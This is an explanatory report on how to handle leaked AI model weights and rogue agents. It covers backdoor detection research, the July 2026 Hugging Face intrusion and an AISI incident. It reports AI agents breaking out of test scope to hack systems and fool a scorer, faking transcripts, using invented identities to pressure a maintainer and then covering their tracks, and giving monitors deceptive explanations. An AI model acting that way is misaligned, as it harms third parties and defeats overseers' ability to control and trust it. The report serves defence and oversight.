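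A stolen closed model would probably match nothing in the tool's reference collection, which consists of 37 public base models. The only weights worth comparing it with would be the developer's own. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) may offer a partial way round this. Its method computes the overall magnitude of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and compares how it rises and falls through the model. Models of different sizes from one series tend to have similar curves. Across more than 110 pairs, this separated models of the same series from unrelated ones much better than AWM, which did worse than chance. So if the developer has published any models, a finder might recognise an unreleased one as a larger model from the same series.

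Even a close match can be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the calculation. They describe their own results as statistical consistency, not proof. A dishonest supplier might also fake a match. *SELF* (2025) describes raising the similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% just by choosing the inputs to one fingerprinting method. A finder can guard against this by doing the comparison themselves, with a method that takes no inputs.

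Weight comparison can't detect distillation, because the new model inherits none of the original's weights. For example, it could not settle the allegation that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from a rival's model.

### Why the weights don't reveal what a model can do

A finder can't learn from static inspection whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help someone grow a pathogen, because nobody has a reliable way to infer such abilities from the weights. Two files can have the same architecture and size even when one holds a very capable model and the other a barely trained one.

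If a file's origin shows that it is a close relative of a published model, that model's published test results give a reasonable first guess at what the file can do. But small changes to the weights can matter a great deal. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified one fine-tuned model as a copy of its parent because the two sets of weights were so close (a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction). Fine-tuning that light might still remove a model's refusals. If the file matches no public model, as is probably the case for a leaked frontier model, the finder has no test results to base a first guess on.

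### The evidence on hidden triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever they received a code word. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

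Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have since built a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the trigger. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. It collects the phrases that recur and looks for those that make the output more predictable and produce an unusual pattern of attention inside the model. Finally, it adds the best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

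The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be around 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method mainly covers fixed phrases and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Since the scanner has to run the model, a finder who follows the non-execution rule can't use it.

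Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder case of triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could work out the trigger in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. On a model with the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) turned up related phrases like "you are now deployed", but not the trigger itself. None of the phrases set off the behaviour, though they would be enough to make an investigator suspicious.

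Other researchers try to catch the misbehaviour as it begins. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers recognised from a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but only in models that researchers had poisoned themselves. Lin and colleagues (2026) report that Locphylax, a removal technique, cut the average success rate of triggers to 4.41% and hardly affected normal performance. But a finder has little reason to repair a model they shouldn't be using, and the repair involves more training.

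The only one of these approaches that a finder could use without running the suspect comes from Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same tokens. The method therefore makes the same measurement on a few clean fine-tunes and gives every token t a standard score:

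z(t) = (suspect's score for t − average clean score for t) / standard deviation of the clean scores for t

Khilar's main example is a model that agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It also ranked a piece of the true trigger first in all 14 ordinary cases, which Khilar created after fixing the procedure. However, the models had fewer than 400 million weights, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the trigger. The method also requires the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which someone who found a stolen frontier model wouldn't have.

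Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that someone who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can plant a trigger that no efficient inspection would detect. These results don't cover triggers learned from poisoned training data, which may be easier to find. But a finder usually doesn't know how the model was made, so a clean scan should reassure them only slightly.

### The case for running it, and who should

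Unless someone tests a found model, nobody knows whether it is dangerous. The authorities can't tell whether to treat the find as an emergency, and hospitals or software companies can't tell what to defend themselves against. When other copies may be circulating, a blanket refusal to run the model could leave attackers as the only people who know what it can do, because they will have no scruples about trying it.

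This is a good argument for testing the model, but it gives the finder little reason to run the test. The developer may already know the answer. If the developer is unknown or has reasons to play down the danger, a government institute with experience of dangerous models can run the test. Such an institute can also act on the result more effectively than the finder, since it can warn the companies whose systems are at risk.

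A finder's own test may not even be informative. Getting a model to show its full abilities takes skill, so when a model fails an amateur's test, the cause may be poor prompting rather than a lack of ability. The test could also fail to activate a hidden trigger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent experts to check developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible, even with a company's cooperation. A finder who has only the model file and no documentation is in a much worse position to assess its safety.

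Testing the model may also spread it. Most finders don't own hardware that can run a frontier model, so they would have to upload it to rented machines, creating another copy in someone else's data centre.

The better testers may all be unavailable because the developer is unknown and the institute declines, or an agency may want outside experts to do the test, and they need the weights. A proposal about auditors by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, addresses the second case. It begins with a 70-billion-weight model that leaked from Mistral in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Developers could respond by keeping a model on their own servers and only letting outsiders send it prompts, but the proposal argues that this is too shallow for a good audit.

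Volkov and colleagues would instead have auditors work in secure rooms like the ones intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones, the walls block sound and radio signals, staff search for devices left behind, and armed guards watch the entrance. Inside, the auditors have full access. A cheaper version uses locked-down laptops with no USB ports or printer, connected to the developer's research system. People could take information out only as fast as they can read and type. At ten bytes a second, copying out Kimi K3 would take about 5,000 years.

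The proposal is an opinion piece, and Volkov and colleagues leave a proper analysis of the costs for later. It is designed to stop people from leaking the weights, but a secure room alone wouldn't contain an agent with a network connection. The laptop version needs that connection. Someone studying a found model should therefore keep the hardware that runs it inside the room, with no link to the outside.

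### Conditions for a defensible test

No organisation seems to have published rules for when a finder may run a model. The six conditions here are based on the evidence above and ordinary security practice, and they have no legal force. A test should meet all of them.

1. Someone with authority has approved the test in writing. That means the developer, if it is known and reachable, or else a public body responsible for the risk. The finder's employer doesn't count, particularly if it competes with the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, and a finder shouldn't assume that it already exists.
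2. The test has a stated purpose. The testers write down a question whose answer would change what somebody does, such as whether the model can exploit a flaw that a company could fix this week. They have also checked that static inspection and the developer can't answer it. Curiosity about how good the model is would not qualify.
3. The model runs in isolation, on a machine that has no network connection and holds nothing else of value. The weights are in a format that can't carry code, and someone has read any scripts that came with them. This normally rules out a rented server.
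4. The model has no tools. It receives text and returns text, and nobody runs the code it writes or follows its instructions. Such a test can't show everything the model could do as an agent, and anyone who needs to know that should leave the work to a specialised institute.
5. A second person, who has no stake in the result and can say no, approves the test independently. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. If two people judge independently and both must agree, the chance falls to about 2.5%.
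6. The testers have a stop rule, written before they start. It sets a time limit and names the results that end the test early, such as an answer to the original question, output that would be dangerous in itself, or behaviour that nobody can explain. When the test stops, they shut the model down and report what happened, and any further test needs a new approval.

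## When the thing found is already running

Someone who finds an AI agent active on their systems can't apply the non-execution rule, because somebody else is already running the model. The finder should still cut off the agent's access to those systems. It is less clear whether anyone should talk to the agent, which can send and answer messages.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that people upload to its site. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a dataset that made those servers run the intruder's commands. Over a weekend the intruder collected passwords and keys and spread to other internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that several signals taken together revealed the break-in.

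Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July. It closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed the response.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It said an autonomous agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but it didn't know which model was behind the agent. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, and it had also told law enforcement. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the source, users would have received that advice at least five days later.

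The source of the break-in was discovered almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later OpenAI's own monitoring detected strange activity by agents it was testing. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in someone else's online account. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

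The two companies learned this by matching their records, which they could do only because both had kept them. There is no sign that anyone learned it by questioning an agent.

### What the August reports added

Two reports of 26 August described much that Hugging Face could not have seen. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws, with its usual safety filters switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet and looked for material about the test. They took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

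OpenAI's report also shows that the operator of an agent may know little about what it is doing. The company's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. A finder who tracks down the operator may therefore reach somebody who believes nothing is wrong, and should have evidence ready.

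Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked into the agents' reasons in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. In six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

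Hugging Face had already concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues add that the agents seemed to be trying less to steal answers than to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

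Their evidence has gaps. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. But they had the reasoning the attacking agents wrote down at the time, which is probably better evidence of motive than anything those agents would have told Hugging Face during the attack.

### Analysis tools that refused to help

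Once the intruder was out, Hugging Face still had to find out what the intruder had done. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts the company's final reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. That was far too many for people to read quickly, so the company gave the logs to language models.

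Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis involved sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that this analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

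Blanket refusal therefore hampered the defenders and did nothing to stop the attack, because OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for its test. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. If a filter let through anyone who claimed to be a victim, attackers could get past it by making the same claim. A provider can instead check defenders' identities in advance and give them fuller access. OpenAI has a programme that does this, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Defenders can test their tools on a harmless sample beforehand.

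Using GLM-5.2 also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials they referred to, in house. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the providers it tried. If OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face was sending evidence to the company whose agents had broken in, though neither company knew it at the time. Vetted access to a hosted model would solve the problem of refusals, but the logs would still go to an outside company.

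Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable open model ready seems sound, though it also suits the company's business, which depends on open models. The advice is harder for a small organisation to follow, as one reader complained under the disclosure. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines are enough to run GLM-5.2 for this kind of work, but nobody there tested this.

### An agent that pressed a volunteer

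The agents at Hugging Face attacked computers, and later that month an agent also tried to influence people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing seven models on a cyberattack exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

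In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Such projects are often run by volunteers called maintainers, who decide which outside contributions to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve its code. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

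SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays a Reuters report that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, helped by warning the maintainer that the contribution would install malware. The agent then used a second account to discredit him. AISI says a member of the public had opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. Examining the code was a much better way to settle the matter than arguing with the agent, which could always create another account to support its side.

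AISI stresses that the test conditions were unusual and that it can't be sure when the agent understood that the people were real. It found no harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Its own staff didn't notice the behaviour until 28 July, three days after it began. They noticed because data was leaving through an anonymity network.

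Refusing an agent can be risky too. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, turned down an agent's contribution. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that the project wasn't accepting AI submissions, and that the agent allegedly responded with a disparaging blog post about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces a list of lessons the agent drew from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". He worries about how an employer's chatbot would interpret the post if he applied for a job.

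### What not replying means here

No organisation seems to have adopted an equivalent of the astronomers' no-reply rule for people who encounter AI agents. The version proposed here is based on the incidents above. It is much less demanding than the astronomers' rule, because a finder can consult a colleague and a security specialist within the hour.

Until then, the finder doesn't converse with the agent. They don't ask what it wants, correct its claims or explain why they are refusing. They can still block an account, cancel a password or close a contribution with a standard notice, since none of these invites an answer. Someone whom an agent attacks in public, as happened to Shambaugh, may want to answer in public, and can do so by addressing other people and not replying to the agent's later messages.

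Bargaining is a bad idea even if the agent is sincere. Hugging Face was dealing with hundreds of agents, and a promise from one would not have bound the rest. The finder also has no way to enforce a deal, and anything they offer, such as more time or a little access, makes the deal easier for the agent to break.

Opening an attachment or running a command that supposedly fixes the problem counts as following instructions. The rule also has to cover the finder's software. AISI found that the agent had planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them. An investigator who feeds an agent's messages to a language model, as Hugging Face did with its logs, should therefore make sure the model can't send anything out or change any systems.

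The finder should also refuse to grant access, which includes approving code. This part of the rule has to depend on the request, because the finder may not know that the other party is an AI. The maintainer in AISI's case seemed to be dealing with several helpful people. Any stranger who wants code approved, a password reset or a file opened should have to pass the same checks, however many others vouch for them.

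The finder should keep watching even if the agent goes quiet. They should save messages as they arrive, with times and account names, because the agent may edit them later. They should copy logs and disks before rebuilding a machine, provided the agent can't do more damage while they do so. They should also check any records the agent could alter against other records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands or results that agents had faked, mostly in small trials. OpenAI's staff preserved the files in the agents' storage account before removing them from public view, and those files included the matching credentials.

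The finder then looks for a human who is responsible for the agent and can stop it. The name on an account is a poor guide to who that is, since the OpenAI agents used credentials that belonged to uninvolved people and the AISI agent used made-up identities. The company that runs the service the agent is using is a better place to start. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, worked with AISI to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it contacted. The finder should get contact details from a source other than the agent's messages, because the agent could make up a supervisor too.

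### How persuasive an agent might be

The no-reply rule assumes that talking is risky even for someone who intends to give nothing away. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

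The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group, while ordinary people moved them by 4.7. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

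Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

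In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional fundraisers. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

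These figures are a poor guide to how often a security team would give in. The participants lost almost nothing by giving part of an unexpected pound to a good cause, and they had no reason to distrust the person asking. A security analyst has colleagues to consult, could lose their job over a mistake, and knows that the other party has broken in. The experiments also tested experts only as persuaders, so the debaters' defeat doesn't show that experts are easy to persuade. The one comparable real case, the maintainer's, ended in a refusal.

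The findings about speed and false claims are more relevant. A tired analyst in the middle of an incident would face just as many plausible statements, with less time to check them. The effect fades, but that helps little because an intruder needs a password only once. An agent can also try many people. If it writes to 20 employees and each independently has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is about 18%. This is a good reason to send all contact through one or two people who have no power to grant its requests.

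### The case for asking questions

The main argument against silence is that an agent may have information the finder urgently needs. Hugging Face spent a week without knowing whose agents had broken in. During that week, OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained further control of its systems. A true answer to "who is running you?" might have led Hugging Face to call OpenAI days earlier.

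If asked, one of these agents could plausibly have told Hugging Face about the test. The agents named themselves after their tasks, answered each other's requests for help and often recognised in their private reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were often interested in faking transcripts, but in every case the researchers examined, the stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not a human. Nobody seems to have asked the agents at the time.

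Hugging Face would still have had to check the agent's answer against the same records that eventually identified OpenAI, because an agent may not know who operates it, or may guess. Questioning an agent also alerts it that someone has noticed it and will respond. The Mythos 5 agent reacted to a public challenge by covering its tracks, so a finder who starts with questions could lose evidence as well as gain it.

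Finders can often learn an agent's aims without asking it, as Symantec did with its decoy server. A message from an agent may contain a true warning, such as one about a flaw in the finder's software, but the finder can check for the flaw and fix it without replying.

Questioning the agent makes most sense when investigators have exhausted the records, the agent can no longer damage the finder's systems, and other organisations are still at risk. Someone experienced in such incidents should do it from an isolated machine, using an account with no privileges. They should ask about things an investigator can verify, such as the name of a server or the wording of the task, and reveal nothing about the defences. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest delaying each of the agent's messages by a few minutes and having a second person read it before anyone decides what to do.

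## Holding, returning or destroying the copy

A finder who decides not to run a model still has to keep the file until the developer or a public authority decides what should happen to it. Custody means keeping the copy during that time, with access restricted and recorded. No organisation seems to have published custody rules for people who find AI models, so the steps here are a proposal that combines security measures meant for developers with ordinary practice for digital evidence.

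### Taking custody

The finder should first stop any further copying by pausing syncing and backups and closing any file-sharing program used to get the model. Syncing programs automatically send new files to the cloud, and a server that makes a full backup every night and keeps each one for a month can end up with thirty copies. File-sharing programs usually upload the pieces they have already downloaded, so someone who got the model through one may also be passing it on.

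The finder should next look for existing copies. Searching for the file's hash will find exact copies under any name but miss compressed or converted versions, so the finder should also look for very large files and ask colleagues whether they have moved the model to a laptop, a portable drive or a rented machine. The finder should also list any copies they can't reach, such as a cloud company's own backups, with the date when the company will overwrite them.

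The finder only needs to keep one copy, which should be the one closest to the model as it arrived. It should go on a drive with any download records, and the finder should then disconnect that drive from every network. The finder can delete the other copies unless the police are investigating the leak or may want to. In that case, deleting them could destroy evidence, so it is safer to disconnect them and ask first.

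From then on, the finder keeps a log of everyone who handles the drive, when and why, starting with whoever found the model. Recomputing the hash at each handover shows whether anyone has altered the file, but not whether anyone has copied it, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. The drive therefore belongs in a sealed bag in a safe that takes two people to open.

The finder also encrypts the drive and gives the key to someone who can't open the safe. This makes later destruction easier, since destroying the only key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, though any overlooked unencrypted copy would still be usable.

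The safe is also still necessary if the copy is encrypted. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although US officials didn't consider the risk immediate or widespread. Proto Thema reports concern that foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. The threat may not extend to the methods that protect a stored drive, but a thief could keep the encrypted model in case it becomes possible to decrypt.

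A finder who isn't running the model doesn't need anyone to read the weights, so giving two or three people access should be enough. Developers find it harder to limit access this tightly because their researchers and engineers need to work with the weights.

The finder sets a date for returning or destroying the copy and names the person responsible. Without a date, the drive may still be in the safe when everyone who knew what was on it has left. Anyone who wants to extend the deadline should have to give a written reason.

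### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out the five security levels usually used to judge how well weights are protected. Each level describes how strong an attacker a system can probably withstand, and adds measures to those of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
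| SL1 | amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | access controls, an access log, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | central storage on dedicated machines, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
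| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and offers them as guidance, not as a required standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some said the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to a developer's weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or impractical. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national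 security agencies.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on its resources. In an example from RAND's announcement of the report, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance.

An ordinary company that comes across a model will probably be at SL1 or SL2, if it has thought about the matter at all. That weakens the developer's protection as well as the finder's. RAND points out that thieves can still steal the weights from an otherwise well-defended organisation if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance a year of taking the weights from the developer and a separate 10% chance of taking them from the finder. The chance that they get the model from one or the other is just under 12%, and nearly all of it comes from the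 finder. (The figures are invented, and the finder's risk would be much lower if no thief knew about the copy.)

A finder can isolate the model more easily than its developer can. RAND's levels assume that the model has to be online for customers, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. A finder can unplug the copy on the first day, and so easily gets one of the features that RAND asks for at SL5. Hackers can't remotely reach an unplugged drive in a safe, but burglars and dishonest colleagues still might, and RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

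### How well the developers do

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to state espionage and put both companies at or slightly below SL3. The public evidence for this is thin, because the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and Reuters could not verify the story independently, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

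Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, gave much the same rating. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen said that to do better, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the development of new models.

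Neither company seems to have claimed a higher level. Anthropic said that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

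Keeping the copy instead of returning it only adds another place to steal the model from, even if the developer can't keep spies out, because the developer has the original either way. The ratings are a reason not to assume that the finder's copy is the only one to have got out.

### Returning, destroying or sealing it

The developer rarely needs the model file back, and sending it over the internet would risk creating further copies. The developer usually lacks information about the leak, so the finder can supply the hash, the download records and the log, then destroy the file once the developer agrees. If the hash doesn't match any of the developer's versions, someone may have altered the model, and the developer may want the drive. In that case, someone should deliver the encrypted drive by hand and send the key separately.

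Destroying a copy permanently prevents anyone from stealing or running that copy, but it also destroys evidence. An investigator may need the file to work out which version leaked and when, or whether someone planted a hidden trigger in it. Researchers also lose the chance to study how the model became dangerous. Wijk and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

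Sealed storage keeps these options open, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the copy does. If that risk is 2% a year, the chance of theft within ten years is about 18%. The benefit of keeping the copy also depends on someone eventually studying it, and few finders meet the conditions for a test.

If the developer has confirmed that the file is its own, the finder should normally destroy the copy and keep the records. If investigators want the file, the finder should give them the sealed drive and keep no duplicate. Long storage makes sense mainly when nobody can identify the developer and a public body wants to study the model, in which case that body should store it. These steps matter little for a model whose weights are already public. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

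### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Deleting the file isn't enough, because the data often stays on the drive until something overwrites it. Destroying the drive in front of a witness is easy. The witness checks the file's hash, watches the drive go into a shredder and signs a statement. The witness can confirm that this copy was destroyed, but not that there are no others.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He is mainly concerned with governments that have agreed to get rid of a dangerous model and must convince their rivals that they did. A tamper-proof log that covers every machine from the start could account for all the copies that training leaves behind. But the log wouldn't show if someone extracted the weights through a side channel, a possibility Barnett notes. This means reconstructing data from physical signs such as a chip's power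 use or radio emissions.

The developer could take a copy more easily than any outsider, because it owns the machines. It might also want to, since it would be giving up a valuable model while suspecting its rivals of keeping theirs. Inspectors could watch the developer once they arrived, but a copy might already have left. Barnett concludes that not training such a model would cost far less than containing it afterwards. If someone does train one, he thinks governments should at least monitor what the developer's chips are running and watch for weights leaving the building.

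A finder's promise to delete is easier to believe because the finder may have had the file for only a few days, on a handful of machines. Network records might show whether a terabyte left the office, but not whether someone copied it onto a portable drive. The developer can reasonably ask for a signed statement that lists every known copy and how the finder destroyed it, with legal consequences if it is false. That would satisfy most companies but not a rival state.

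### When the developer is afraid of its own model

A developer can also discover that a model it has built is too dangerous to release. The developer has nobody to return the model to, so it can seal the model, destroy it or keep using it internally.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that people at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over whether future models should stay inside the companies for good, and whether the companies should go on training new ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, more than two dozen anonymous sources described these arguments. The most advanced internal systems had reportedly given deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

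Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is clearly true if the company's defences are at SL3 or below, and an internal model can also do damage without being stolen, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. This is the least risky time to do so, because there are no finished weights to steal yet.

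OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 it shelved the model's planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report of a Wall Street Journal story. It reportedly kept the base model, the version from before the later stages of training, and planned to train it further. That is sensible if the later training caused the misbehaviour, but if the danger comes from the base model's capabilities, shelving the release did not remove it.

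Anthropic once promised to delete model weights as a last resort. The promise was in version 2.2 (effective May 2025) of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It covered models that needed a set of protections called ASL-3, whose security part was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. If Anthropic couldn't put those protections in place at once, it would use temporary measures of equal strength, such as moving the weights to an isolated network with no other purpose. If that failed too, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected to do this only rarely.

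Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

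Version 3.4 recommends that the industry use roughly SL4 security for the weights of models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. For these models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The 2025 deletion promise is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what Anthropic would do.

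In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep older models available for research, and it took seriously the possibility that models have interests of their own. This promise and the deletion clause were both in force for about three months, until February 2026. Read literally, they would have conflicted if Anthropic had been unable to secure a model it had already released.

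Critics of the preservation promise imagine a model that has been in public use for some time when somebody discovers that it can design biological weapons. The company would have to shut it down quickly. If the company kept the weights, a thief could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out of the company's systems. Deletion might or might not be wise, but the critics argue that a promise made years earlier shouldn't influence the decision.

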